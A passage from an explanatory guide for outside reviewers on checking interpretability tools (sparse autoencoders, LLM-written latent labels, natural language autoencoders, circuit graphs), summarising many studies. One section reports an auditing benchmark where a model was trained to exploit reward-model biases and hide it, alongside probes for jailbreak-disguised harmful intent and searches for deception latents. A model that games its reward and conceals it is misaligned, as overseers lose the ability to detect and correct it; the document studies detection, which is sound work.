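The experiment used one small model, an older type of SAE, and a single training run for each dataset, so the factor of 32 may not carry over to Gemma Scope 2. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model, before its chat training. The base-model SAE trained on chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's SAE trained on web text, so the training text mattered more for this task than the version of the model.

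DeepMind's first Gemma Scope had a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues write that its chat-model SAEs were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. They found that a short period of additional training on real replies helped, and they saw little difference between this and training an SAE on chat data from scratch. Gemma Scope 2 includes this additional training. Released dictionaries may now have the same weakness on agent transcripts that they had on chat in 2024, and a group that studies agents could adapt one in the same way.

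### Comparing the dictionary with a simple probe

The easiest check is to train a probe, a simple classifier, on the same activations as the dictionary. If the probe finds a property that no latent captures, the activations contained that information and the dictionary failed to isolate it.

Smith and colleagues did this for harmful intent, using the Gemma 2 9B chat model and Gemma Scope. They trained on 4,046 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and ordinary instructions from another. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks and turned others into harmless tasks, such as counting the words in the request.

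The main test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training. Smith and colleagues expected the SAE to do well on this test, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on coincidental patterns in the training set.

Instead, the probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. Around 20 latents together could, but they performed distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

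Another test showed that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. Performance fell by only 0.0018 on familiar test prompts, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who tested only on familiar prompts would have missed most of the loss.

Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of three explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would lose to a probe. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones.

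Other researchers have found similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAEs with simpler methods and concluded that current SAEs have shortcomings, although they might be useful for other tasks. A related post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well SAEs perform on the tasks people care about. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) used Gemma 2 SAEs to study whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. Probes beat SAE latents on data similar to the probes' training data, while the latents transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

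The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones seemed to represent question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for them. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probe, which makes the comparison slightly unfair to the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues found this kind of flaw with simpler methods, but DeepMind noticed this one through the SAE.

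The update is also evidence that developers disclose weaknesses in the tools they release. DeepMind published these results about its own dictionaries nine months before it released Gemma Scope 2, and said that the field had probably invested too much in SAEs.

An outside reviewer can also train a probe without the developer's training data or settings. They collect labelled examples, train the probe at the layer the dictionary covers, and compare it with the best latent on examples from a different source. But a probe can find only what the reviewer thought to label, whereas an SAE might reveal something unexpected. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information it detects.

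### Comparing it with random directions

A dictionary's good scores mean little if a partly random dictionary can match them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial data and real models.

Each activation in the artificial data was built from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The directions an SAE should find were therefore known exactly, and each SAE was given the right number of latents and of active latents. In the more realistic version, where some directions were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most common. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each token, recovered 43%.

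The three weak types included JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and Gemma Scope 2 combines elements of both. The result probably can't be used to estimate how many of Gemma 3's concepts DeepMind's dictionaries contain, because real concepts are not independent random directions. But it shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance and still miss most of what produced the data.

Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, along with versions that were only partly trainable. One version fixed its latents' directions at random values. Another fixed the part that determines when each latent is active. A third, the "soft-frozen" version, let the directions move but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

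These baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. On interpretability, which measures how well a language model can predict when a latent will be active from the latent's description, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs scored 0.90. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for finding a labelled concept with a few latents, and 0.73 and 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's factual answers.

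The soft-frozen SAEs behind these numbers are far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have 36% of its squared length perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. The strictly frozen versions were clearly worse at reconstruction, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance against 85% for a trained SAE. With fixed random directions, the score for changing factual answers also fell to around 0.6. So trained SAEs do learn something that random ones lack, but the interpretability and concept-finding tests are bad at detecting it.

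Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one A100 processor to train each SAE, which many university groups can manage. A reviewer who can't do this can still apply the idea by shuffling the labels, repeating the search for the best latent, and measuring how well it does. With 262,000 latents to choose from, some latent will match almost any small set of labels by chance. If the best latent separates the real labels with 85% accuracy and the shuffled ones with 80%, the finding is weak. Testing the chosen latent on examples not used in the search also guards against chance matches.

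### Training again with a different seed

An SAE starts from random numbers set by a "seed". If the latents corresponded to the concepts the model uses, training again with another seed ought to produce mostly the same latents. But in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the latents recurred across seeds for SAEs with 131,000 latents on one part of Llama 3 8B, even though the model and training data were the same.

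The researchers saw the same problem in three language models, with two datasets and several types of SAE. An older type, trained with a penalty that reduces both the number of active latents and their strength, was more stable than TopK. They concluded that an SAE divides up activations in a useful way but doesn't give a complete or universal list of the model's features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the latents of other SAEs. They found, for example, that an "Einstein" latent could be broken down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Neither description is obviously the right one. They advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

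However, a latent that doesn't recur may still reflect something real. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan) summarises later work by Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that sets of latents from different seeds largely cover the same part of the activation space, even when the individual latents differ. Two dictionaries might divide "French cities" differently and still contain the same information. This is reassuring for researchers who use the latents together, but much less so for those whose argument depends on a single latent.

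For Gemma Scope 2, an outsider can run this check without training anything, because DeepMind released dictionaries trained with additional seeds. These cover the four layers where it trained the full range of settings, but only one combination of width and sparsity. The reviewer compares the latent's direction with those in a dictionary from another seed and finds the most similar one. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Checking ten latents takes a few lines of code.

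A latent that recurs across random seeds is probably not an accident of initialization. It might still reflect a flaw shared by every run, because all the runs use the same training text and objective. For example, if refusals are too rare in that text for a refusal latent to form, every run will lack one.

### Separating out unusually large activations

In many models, a few tokens, often at the start of the text, have far larger activations than the rest. These "massive activations" attract the model's attention largely regardless of the text's content. They can also make a single direction account for most of the variance, which distorts two common ways of judging a dictionary.

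One is the reconstruction score. An SAE can rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly and get a high score while doing a poor job on everything else. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, Delisle and Tan show that:

`error outside that direction ÷ reported error ≈ 1 / (1 − w)`

When one dominant direction accounts for 90% of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about ten times the reported figure. SAEs trained on Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

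Researchers often rank latents by importance, removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents ranked highest by this measure did not recur in a dictionary trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

Delisle and Tan traced this to the objective, which penalizes the number of active latents but not how strongly they activate. An SAE can therefore reconstruct one very large component from many different combinations of latents with the same penalty, and different seeds lead to different combinations. When they added a penalty on activation strength to the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred across seeds rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

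How much this matters depends on the model and the dictionary. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top latents recurred across seeds, so the ranking was sound. For Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error, so a dictionary that appeared to leave 10% of the variance unexplained would leave about 21% unexplained outside that direction. For Qwen-Scope the ratio was 98.8, but removing the largest activations, as the Qwen Team had done in training, lowered it to about 1.03. The seed experiments did not include Gemma 3, so it is still unknown whether its top-ranked latents are reproducible, though researchers could test this with DeepMind's additional seeds.

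The repair is simple for an existing dictionary. The researcher finds the dominant direction, computes the reconstruction score without it, and excludes from the importance ranking any latent whose squared cosine similarity with that direction is 0.01 or more. This exclusion removed at most 4% of the active latents in Delisle and Tan's SAEs, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 latents then recurred across seeds.

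The researchers also tested the rankings by using five of the top 50 latents to change whether a model preferred "is" or "are". Switching from the original ranking to the new one raised the success rate from 0% to 31.9% in Pythia 1.4B, a mid-sized model, but left it at around 64% in Gemma 2 2B, where the original ranking was already sound.

### When no relevant latent turns up

Reviewers will often search a dictionary for something worrying, such as a latent for deceiving the user, and find nothing. The model might still represent deception. The dictionary might lack a latent for it, or the search might have missed the latent.

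The search can miss a latent because its label is misleading, which needs separate checks, or because it isn't active on the prompts the reviewer tried. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak tested whether the latents active on a noun such as "shovel" stayed active when an adjective came before it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so in principle the original latents should remain active and some for "yellow" should join them. But in SAEs for Gemma 3 270M, some of the noun's latents stopped being active as the researchers added more adjectives, up to five. A latent being inactive on one wording is therefore poor evidence that the concept is absent, and a reviewer should try many wordings before reporting that they found nothing.

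To narrow down the remaining explanations, the reviewer can train one probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions, then compare both with the best few latents, using new examples throughout.

| Original activations | SAE's reconstructions | Best few latents | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe works | Probe works | Work | The dictionary captures the property, and the first search missed it |
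| Probe works | Probe works | Fail | The information is in the dictionary but spread over many latents |
| Probe works | Probe fails | Fail | The dictionary lost the information |
| Probe fails | Probe fails | Fail | The probe found no simple trace of the property at this layer in these examples |

DeepMind's result for harmful intent fits mainly in the second row, with some of the loss described in the third. Only the last row gives much evidence about the model, and even then the property could be present at another layer, in a more complicated form, or in situations the examples didn't cover.

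A failed search should change a reviewer's mind more when the dictionary more often finds properties that are really there. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model represents some hidden goal, and the dictionary never gives a false alarm. If the dictionary would reveal such a goal 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would reveal the goal only 9% of the time, the top of the range for the three weak SAE types in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, the probability falls only to about 19%.

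Nobody knows what fraction of the properties a model represents have a good latent in a released dictionary, but a reviewer can make a rough estimate. They can choose, say, 20 properties that probes detect at the same layer of the model, preferably about as rare as the one in question, and count how many have a good latent. If 12 do, a failed search is moderately informative. If only 3 do, the reviewer should report that and put little weight on the failed search. The estimate is likely to be too high, because the known properties will usually be easier to find than a hidden goal.

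A defensible report of a null result names the dictionary, the layer and the prompts, and gives the probe's result alongside the best latent's. Failing to find a deception latent in one dictionary does not show that the model has no representation of deception.

### Which faults another builder would share

A university or non-profit that built its own dictionary with the same method would still have some of these problems. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own SAEs, as did Delisle and Tan, so no developer's decisions can explain what they found. Any SAE that minimises squared error will favour concepts that are common and account for a lot of variance. Latents will differ between seeds, and dictionaries of different sizes will divide up concepts differently.

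Other weaknesses come from decisions that another builder could make differently. DeepMind chose the mixture of pretraining text and chats, the aggressive penalty on frequent latents, which layers got the full range of settings, and the text for its evaluations. The Qwen Team filtered out very large activations and did not publish the cut-off. None of these decisions looks like an attempt to hide anything, and several have sensible justifications. But if a developer's training text contains few agent transcripts, every outside study that uses the dictionary has the same gap.

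The large activations come from the language model, so everyone who builds a dictionary has to deal with them, but how they prepare the data makes a big difference. OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 rescale each token's activation separately. Delisle and Tan found that, on the rescaled activations, the error outside the dominant direction was only 1.03 times the total error, compared with 10.9 times on the original ones.

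The right remedy depends on the cause. If the training text had a gap, a dictionary that another group trained on different text may include the concept, so it is worth comparing the two. If the concept accounts for too little variance to get its own latent, a second SAE will probably miss it too, and finding nothing in both dictionaries will be weaker evidence than it seems. A probe trained on labelled examples avoids this particular weakness because it is trained to separate the examples, not to reconstruct the activation.

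## Checking descriptions written by a language model

Even a dictionary that passes all four checks returns numbered latents, which most people interpret by their labels. An NLA returns paragraphs instead. A language model writes both the labels and the paragraphs, and fluent wording isn't evidence that a description is right. Even a latent that reproduces perfectly across training runs can have a bad label.

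### How software labels a latent

Software selects the text snippets on which a latent is most active, and a language model writes a phrase describing what they have in common. Neuronpedia's default labeller is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, according to *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Unless someone requests a different labeller, a Google model therefore labels the dictionaries that Google trained on its own models.

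Lin and Chanin describe many of the settings as "vibes-based", including the wording of the prompt, the data given to the labelling model, and how much thinking it does first. Two sensible people could easily choose different settings and get different labels for the same latent.

Researchers usually score a label by testing whether it predicts when the latent is active. A language model receives the label but not the latent's values. In one version, the model guesses how active the latent is on each token, and the score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. In another version, which takes less compute, the model reads a mixture of snippets and picks out the ones where the latent should be active. Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did almost as well as fully trained ones on a test of this general kind, so a high score is not hard to get.

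A high accuracy score can also hide a label that is much too broad. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test uses 50 snippets on which a latent is active and 50 random ones on which it isn't. The scoring model correctly picks 45 of the first group and wrongly picks 2 of the second, for an accuracy of 93%. But if the latent is active on only 1 in 10,000 snippets of ordinary text, a million snippets would include 100 that activate it, 90 of which would fit the label. Another 40,000 or so would fit the label without activating the latent. Someone who expected the latent to be active whenever a text fitted its label would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

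The labelling model usually receives only the examples that activate a latent most strongly, so its label may miss other things the latent responds to when weakly active. If the test snippets come from the same body of text as the labelling examples, a label can score well and still fail on other text. The score also measures only how well the label describes what activates the latent, and a reviewer may care more about how the latent affects the model's output.

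EleutherAI's *Generating Text Using NL to Simulate Activations* describes a stricter test. A language model uses the labels to estimate every latent's value, and researchers put those estimates back into the model being studied. If the labels captured everything, that model's behaviour would barely change. Results so far have been mostly negative. The labels may not be the only cause, since an SAE doesn't reconstruct the activation perfectly even with the true values.

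### Labels in other languages and alphabets

Sripad Karne of Columbia University tested one of these gaps in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert text between them without losing anything. A latent that responds to a sentence's meaning should therefore be active on both versions or on neither.

Karne took 300 professionally translated sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Each had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, making 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 29% of the Serbian ones.

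Karne mainly used Gemma 3 27B, with Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. Karne first compared which latents were active at the end of each text. For an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, an average of 39% of the latents active on either text were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. So the dictionaries contain latents that respond to meaning across languages. Karne found the same pattern in two smaller Gemma 3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope dictionaries.

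The label test used latents that were active on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or a particular language. Such a label implies that the latent should be active on every other version of the sentence too. Karne counted a miss whenever it wasn't. With labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the miss rates were:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
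|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the latents failed to activate on the two Serbian versions about four times as often as on a rewording in English. They also failed on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script, and a difference in meaning can't explain this gap. The same latents were inactive 77–96% of the time on unrelated sentences, so they still responded to some of the meaning in Serbian. Karne suggests that latents are less reliable on forms of a language that are rare in training data. English accounts for 40–45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text, and Serbian for less than 0.3%. These shares are consistent with this explanation, although Karne did not test it directly.

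The difference between English and Serbian is probably somewhat exaggerated. Karne chose latents that were already active in English and Russian, and therefore treats the cross-language figures as upper bounds. The choice doesn't favour either Serbian alphabet. Karne also checked latents only at the last token of each sentence, so a latent active on the word for "mice" in the middle but inactive by the end would count as a miss. Karne repeated the label test on Gemma 3 1B and 12B and found the same ordering, but didn't test other model families.

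Karne also inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels at least partly described their latents' strongest examples. But only 58% of the sentences the latents missed contained the labelled concept. The other sentences lacked it, yet the latents had been active on their English and Russian versions. Many of the apparent failures in Serbian therefore came from labels that were already incomplete in English. This distinction makes little practical difference to a reviewer, because either way the label gives a wrong idea of where the latent is active.

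### One label, four checks

One of Karne's examples is latent 4,430 at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B. Claude labelled it "mice" and Gemini labelled it "animals in studies". It was active on a sentence about formerly diabetic mice in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. These labels and activation results are real, but the results of the checks below are hypothetical.

The reviewer should first hide the supplied label and write their own, after reading the snippets on which the latent is most active and some on which it is only moderately active. With the word "mice" above 20 snippets, it is very hard to notice anything else they have in common. If the reviewer writes "animal experiments in medicine", they now have three candidate labels, which lead to different predictions.

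The next check uses text unlike the examples used for labelling. The reviewer chooses several kinds of sentence for which the candidate labels imply different results, writes 20 of each kind, and counts the sentences in which the latent is active on at least one token.

| Sentences about | Does "mice" fit? | Does "animals in studies" fit? | Latent active (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | 19 of 20 |
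| Mice in a kitchen | Yes | No | 3 of 20 |
| Dogs in a drug trial | No | Yes | 14 of 20 |
| People in a drug trial | No | No | 8 of 20 |
| Mice in a laboratory, in Serbian Cyrillic | Yes | Yes | 11 of 20 |

Gemini's label does much better than Claude's here. But neither predicts the eight sentences about human patients, which suggest that the latent is related to medical trials in general. Anyone who used the latent to search Serbian Cyrillic text for animal experiments would miss nearly half of the relevant text.

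The reviewer then intervenes on the latent to find out whether it affects the model's output. In the notation used for SAEs above, they change the activation x on one token to:

`x′ = x + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ`

Here fᵢ is the latent's current strength, dᵢ is its direction and c is the strength the reviewer wants. Setting c to 0 removes the latent, and a large c strengthens it. The edit doesn't change whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. The reviewer might take the prompt "Before the trial in humans, the team tested the drug in", confirm that the latent is active at the end of the prompt, and remove the latent there. Suppose the probability of "mice" falls from 40% to 25%, "rats" from 15% to 9%, and "dogs" from 5% to 3%. Each probability falls by about 40% of its original value, which fits "animals in studies". If the probability of "mice" alone had fallen, Claude's label would look better.

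For comparison, the reviewer should also remove a few other latents that are about equally active on the same token, since any disturbance of that size might lower the same probabilities. If removing latent 4,430 changes nothing, the label could still be right about what activates it, because the model may not use the latent on this prompt, or other latents may carry the same information.

Finally, a model from another company should write its own description. For this latent the two labels differ, which is reason enough to run the other checks. Agreement is less informative. Claude and Gemini gave another latent the same label, "diseases and conditions", but that latent still missed the Serbian Latin version of a sentence about infectious diseases. Across the study, the ratio of Cyrillic to Latin misses at layer 53 was 1.35 with Claude's labels and 1.36 with Gemini's. Both models had labelled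 latents from the same kind of evidence, so using another company's model guards against one model's habits but not against gaps in the text the models are shown. The second labeller should therefore also get snippets from a different source.

Lin and Chanin found that an NLA can also label latents. They gave the verbalizer a latent's direction in place of an activation and sometimes got a reasonable description, although they don't know why this works. This would be a useful extra description of latent 4,430, but not a fully independent one, because the verbalizer for Gemma starts out as a copy of Gemma and learns its style from Claude.

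### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic builds an NLA from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation inserted where one word of the prompt would be. The reconstructor is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads the description and outputs an estimate, ĥ, of the original activation, h. Both are scaled to length 1, and training tries to minimise the average squared difference between them. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

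`FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)`

Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

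A fresh copy of a language model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never seen one there. Anthropic therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. Anthropic then trained the verbalizer to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the lists. This "warm start" gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

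Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that their prompt for Claude "deliberately leads the witness". They write that this is bound to introduce unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The prompt is one of the most direct ways for a developer's assumptions to get into outside research, because anyone who uses a released NLA on Gemma or Llama gets explanations from a tool that was first trained to imitate Claude's guesses about how another model reads.

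### Why a false description can score well

A description written by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does, just as a file name can identify a photograph without describing it. The training objective rewards only picking out the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make essentially this objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

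Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, and its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev concluded from this that the loop worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple probes classified the same activations better.

Anthropic found little evidence for the worry that the two halves of an NLA might develop a private code. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. But false statements can help reconstruction even without a code. Given a text about Korean royal history, Anthropic's NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. This false detail would still have helped the reconstructor by indicating that the subject was Korean history.

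The objective can also fail to reward true information. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, show that for a description z, even a perfect reconstructor has an expected error of:

`2 − 2‖μ(z)‖`

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that z might refer to. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The average of the four directions is zero, so the expected error is 2. A description that correctly says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but the average of east and west is also zero, and the error is still 2. The verbalizer gains nothing by including this fact.

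### Anthropic's results and stated limits

The most direct evidence that NLAs are useful comes from an automated auditing benchmark. Anthropic turned Claude Haiku 3.5 into a planted-behaviour model, one trained to have a hidden behaviour that the testers know about. It first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score an AI's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent investigated the model and succeeded if it found the root cause of the behaviour.

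Agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic's announcement. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs made no reliable difference.

That is a real improvement, although the agents with NLAs still failed at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that an agent able to search the pretraining text did well without an NLA, and that NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, so the result depended on choosing the right layer.

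The NLA also started as a copy of the planted-behaviour model, which had already learned about the Oxford paper. The verbalizer could therefore have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. This makes the explanation weaker evidence of what the model was computing at that moment, though an auditor looking for leads might not mind. Claude models were the target, the investigator and the grader, and outsiders can't repeat the test because they don't have the weights.

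Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report other limits of the method. NLAs make a substantial number of false claims about the text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the model's reasoning may be just as unreliable and are much harder to check. The verbalizer might infer things that the activation doesn't contain, and some of what the activation contains may be impossible to put into words. NLAs also take a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

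### Outside tests since May 2026

Outsiders have since tested Anthropic's training code and its released NLAs. Lek and colleagues, from three European universities and IBM, repeated the training on Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. They also examined four of Anthropic's released NLAs, including the two on Neuronpedia. Anthropic had not released its evaluation code, so the team wrote its own tests and used a DeepSeek model as the judge.

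They found that the explanations contain a lot of usable information. When the judge saw only an explanation and had to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates, it was right at least 96.6% of the time for all four released NLAs. It also answered questions about features of the text, such as its topic and grammar, with 79% to 86% accuracy.

But the text contradicted or didn't support most of the individual claims, with the share ranging from 76.3% for Gemma 3 27B to 92.6% for Qwen2.5 7B. Some of these claims may be true, since a correct statement about the model's internal state would count as unsupported if the text didn't imply it. Still, many of the errors are plainly made up. For example, given a sentence about a singer's real name, the Qwen NLA supplied three different names, all wrong.

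In Lek and colleagues' own training runs, the explanations became more informative but less accurate as reconstruction improved. The judge got better at telling closely related texts apart, but unsupported claims and writing defects became more common. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat in its Claude models. The difference could come from the models or from the different ways of counting, and nobody seems to have settled which.

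*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), from a research training programme called MATS, looked at what happens when Claude's initial guesses are bad. The researchers used Anthropic's code on Qwen2.5 7B and changed only the instructions given to Claude for the warm start. In one run, every explanation ended with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed this sentence in fewer than 100 steps. This is reassuring because a bias that takes up space without helping reconstruction seems to disappear.

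In another run, Claude had to make every statement false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of an NLA with a normal warm start. But a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the normal one. Reinforcement learning had hardly corrected the NLA with the false warm start, and it had lowered the normal one's share of plausible claims from the 21% measured after the warm start.

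Claude usually quoted the text's last words correctly even when it was supposed to write falsehoods, which probably explains part of this result. An NLA trained on only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, the one about the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of Anthropic's training documents. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, even though its FVE is only 0.61. 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible. The result for Qwen may therefore be too pessimistic for larger models, but it does show that researchers can't use FVE to tell a truthful NLA from one that is almost entirely wrong.

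Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report more encouraging results in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, though they worked at Anthropic and so aren't outside reviewers. They asked Qwen3 8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text itself. A reviewer would hope for this result from a tool that reveals what a model knows but can't report.

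However, longer training did not always help. Results on all the tests improved over the first 100 steps, but some then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. After step 100, the NLAs got no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing also cite research in which NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

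Researchers have tried several repairs. Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for factual claims in the last 50 steps of training, which made checkable claims substantially more accurate. When they used the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction objective, which limited the growth in unsupported claims. An independent researcher reports in *Fixing Rewards for NLA to Reduce Confabulation* that a different reward also helped, but the full paper is still in preparation.

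### Using an NLA in a review

A reviewer should judge an NLA's explanation one claim at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does, because a paragraph can be right about the theme and wrong about everything else. The reviewer should start with the claims about the text, since anyone can check them. If the text supports only 25 of 100 such claims, the reviewer has little reason to trust a claim about the model's intentions more.

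Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend trusting themes more than details, and giving extra weight to a claim that recurs on several neighbouring tokens. They found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. But the repetitions come from applying the same verbalizer to very similar activations, so five repetitions are much weaker evidence than five independent observations.

Testing a claim about the model's state requires comparing explanations of worrying transcripts with explanations of harmless ones on the same subject. Suppose an NLA's explanations mention deception in 20% of the transcripts that worry a reviewer. If they also mention it in 10% of the harmless transcripts, one mention only doubles the odds that a transcript belongs to the worrying group. Neuronpedia's default limit is 120 requests an hour, each covering up to 16 tokens, so a reviewer could collect explanations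 for up to 1,920 tokens an hour without using their own hardware to run the models.

A reviewer can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation by intervention. The reviewer edits the explanation, reconstructs an activation from each version, and adds the difference between the two activations to the model's original activation. Anthropic did this with a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the explanation's references from rabbits to mice, the most common endings were "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time. In a second experiment, they changed "reward" to "penalty" and compared the effect with that of a random direction. The second experiment is a better test because the edit didn't contain the answer they were looking for. Outsiders can run the same kinds of tests with the released NLAs.

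Getting a second description from another company's model is harder than getting a second label, because the verbalizer has to be a copy of the model under study. But the guesses used for the warm start can come from a different model. A group with a few processors could train two NLAs on a small model such as Qwen2.5 7B, one starting from Claude's guesses and one from another company's model's guesses, and see which claims appear in both. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

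## Checking a circuit graph against the original model

Labels and NLA explanations describe a model at one point in its computation. An attribution graph is a bigger claim about how some latents led to others and then to an answer. The software calculates these links in an approximate copy of the model, so a reviewer has to check whether they also hold in the original.

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. Its core calculation comes from *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). The open-source circuit-tracer library follows the same steps, so its users inherit Anthropic's design choices.

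### How the software builds a graph

The software first swaps every MLP block for a transcoder, producing a "replacement model". This makes the computation readable, but the replacement only roughly approximates the original. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of cases. The test excluded the easiest cases, where the original's confidence was at least 80%. Errors also build up from layer to layer because each transcoder receives input already distorted by earlier ones.

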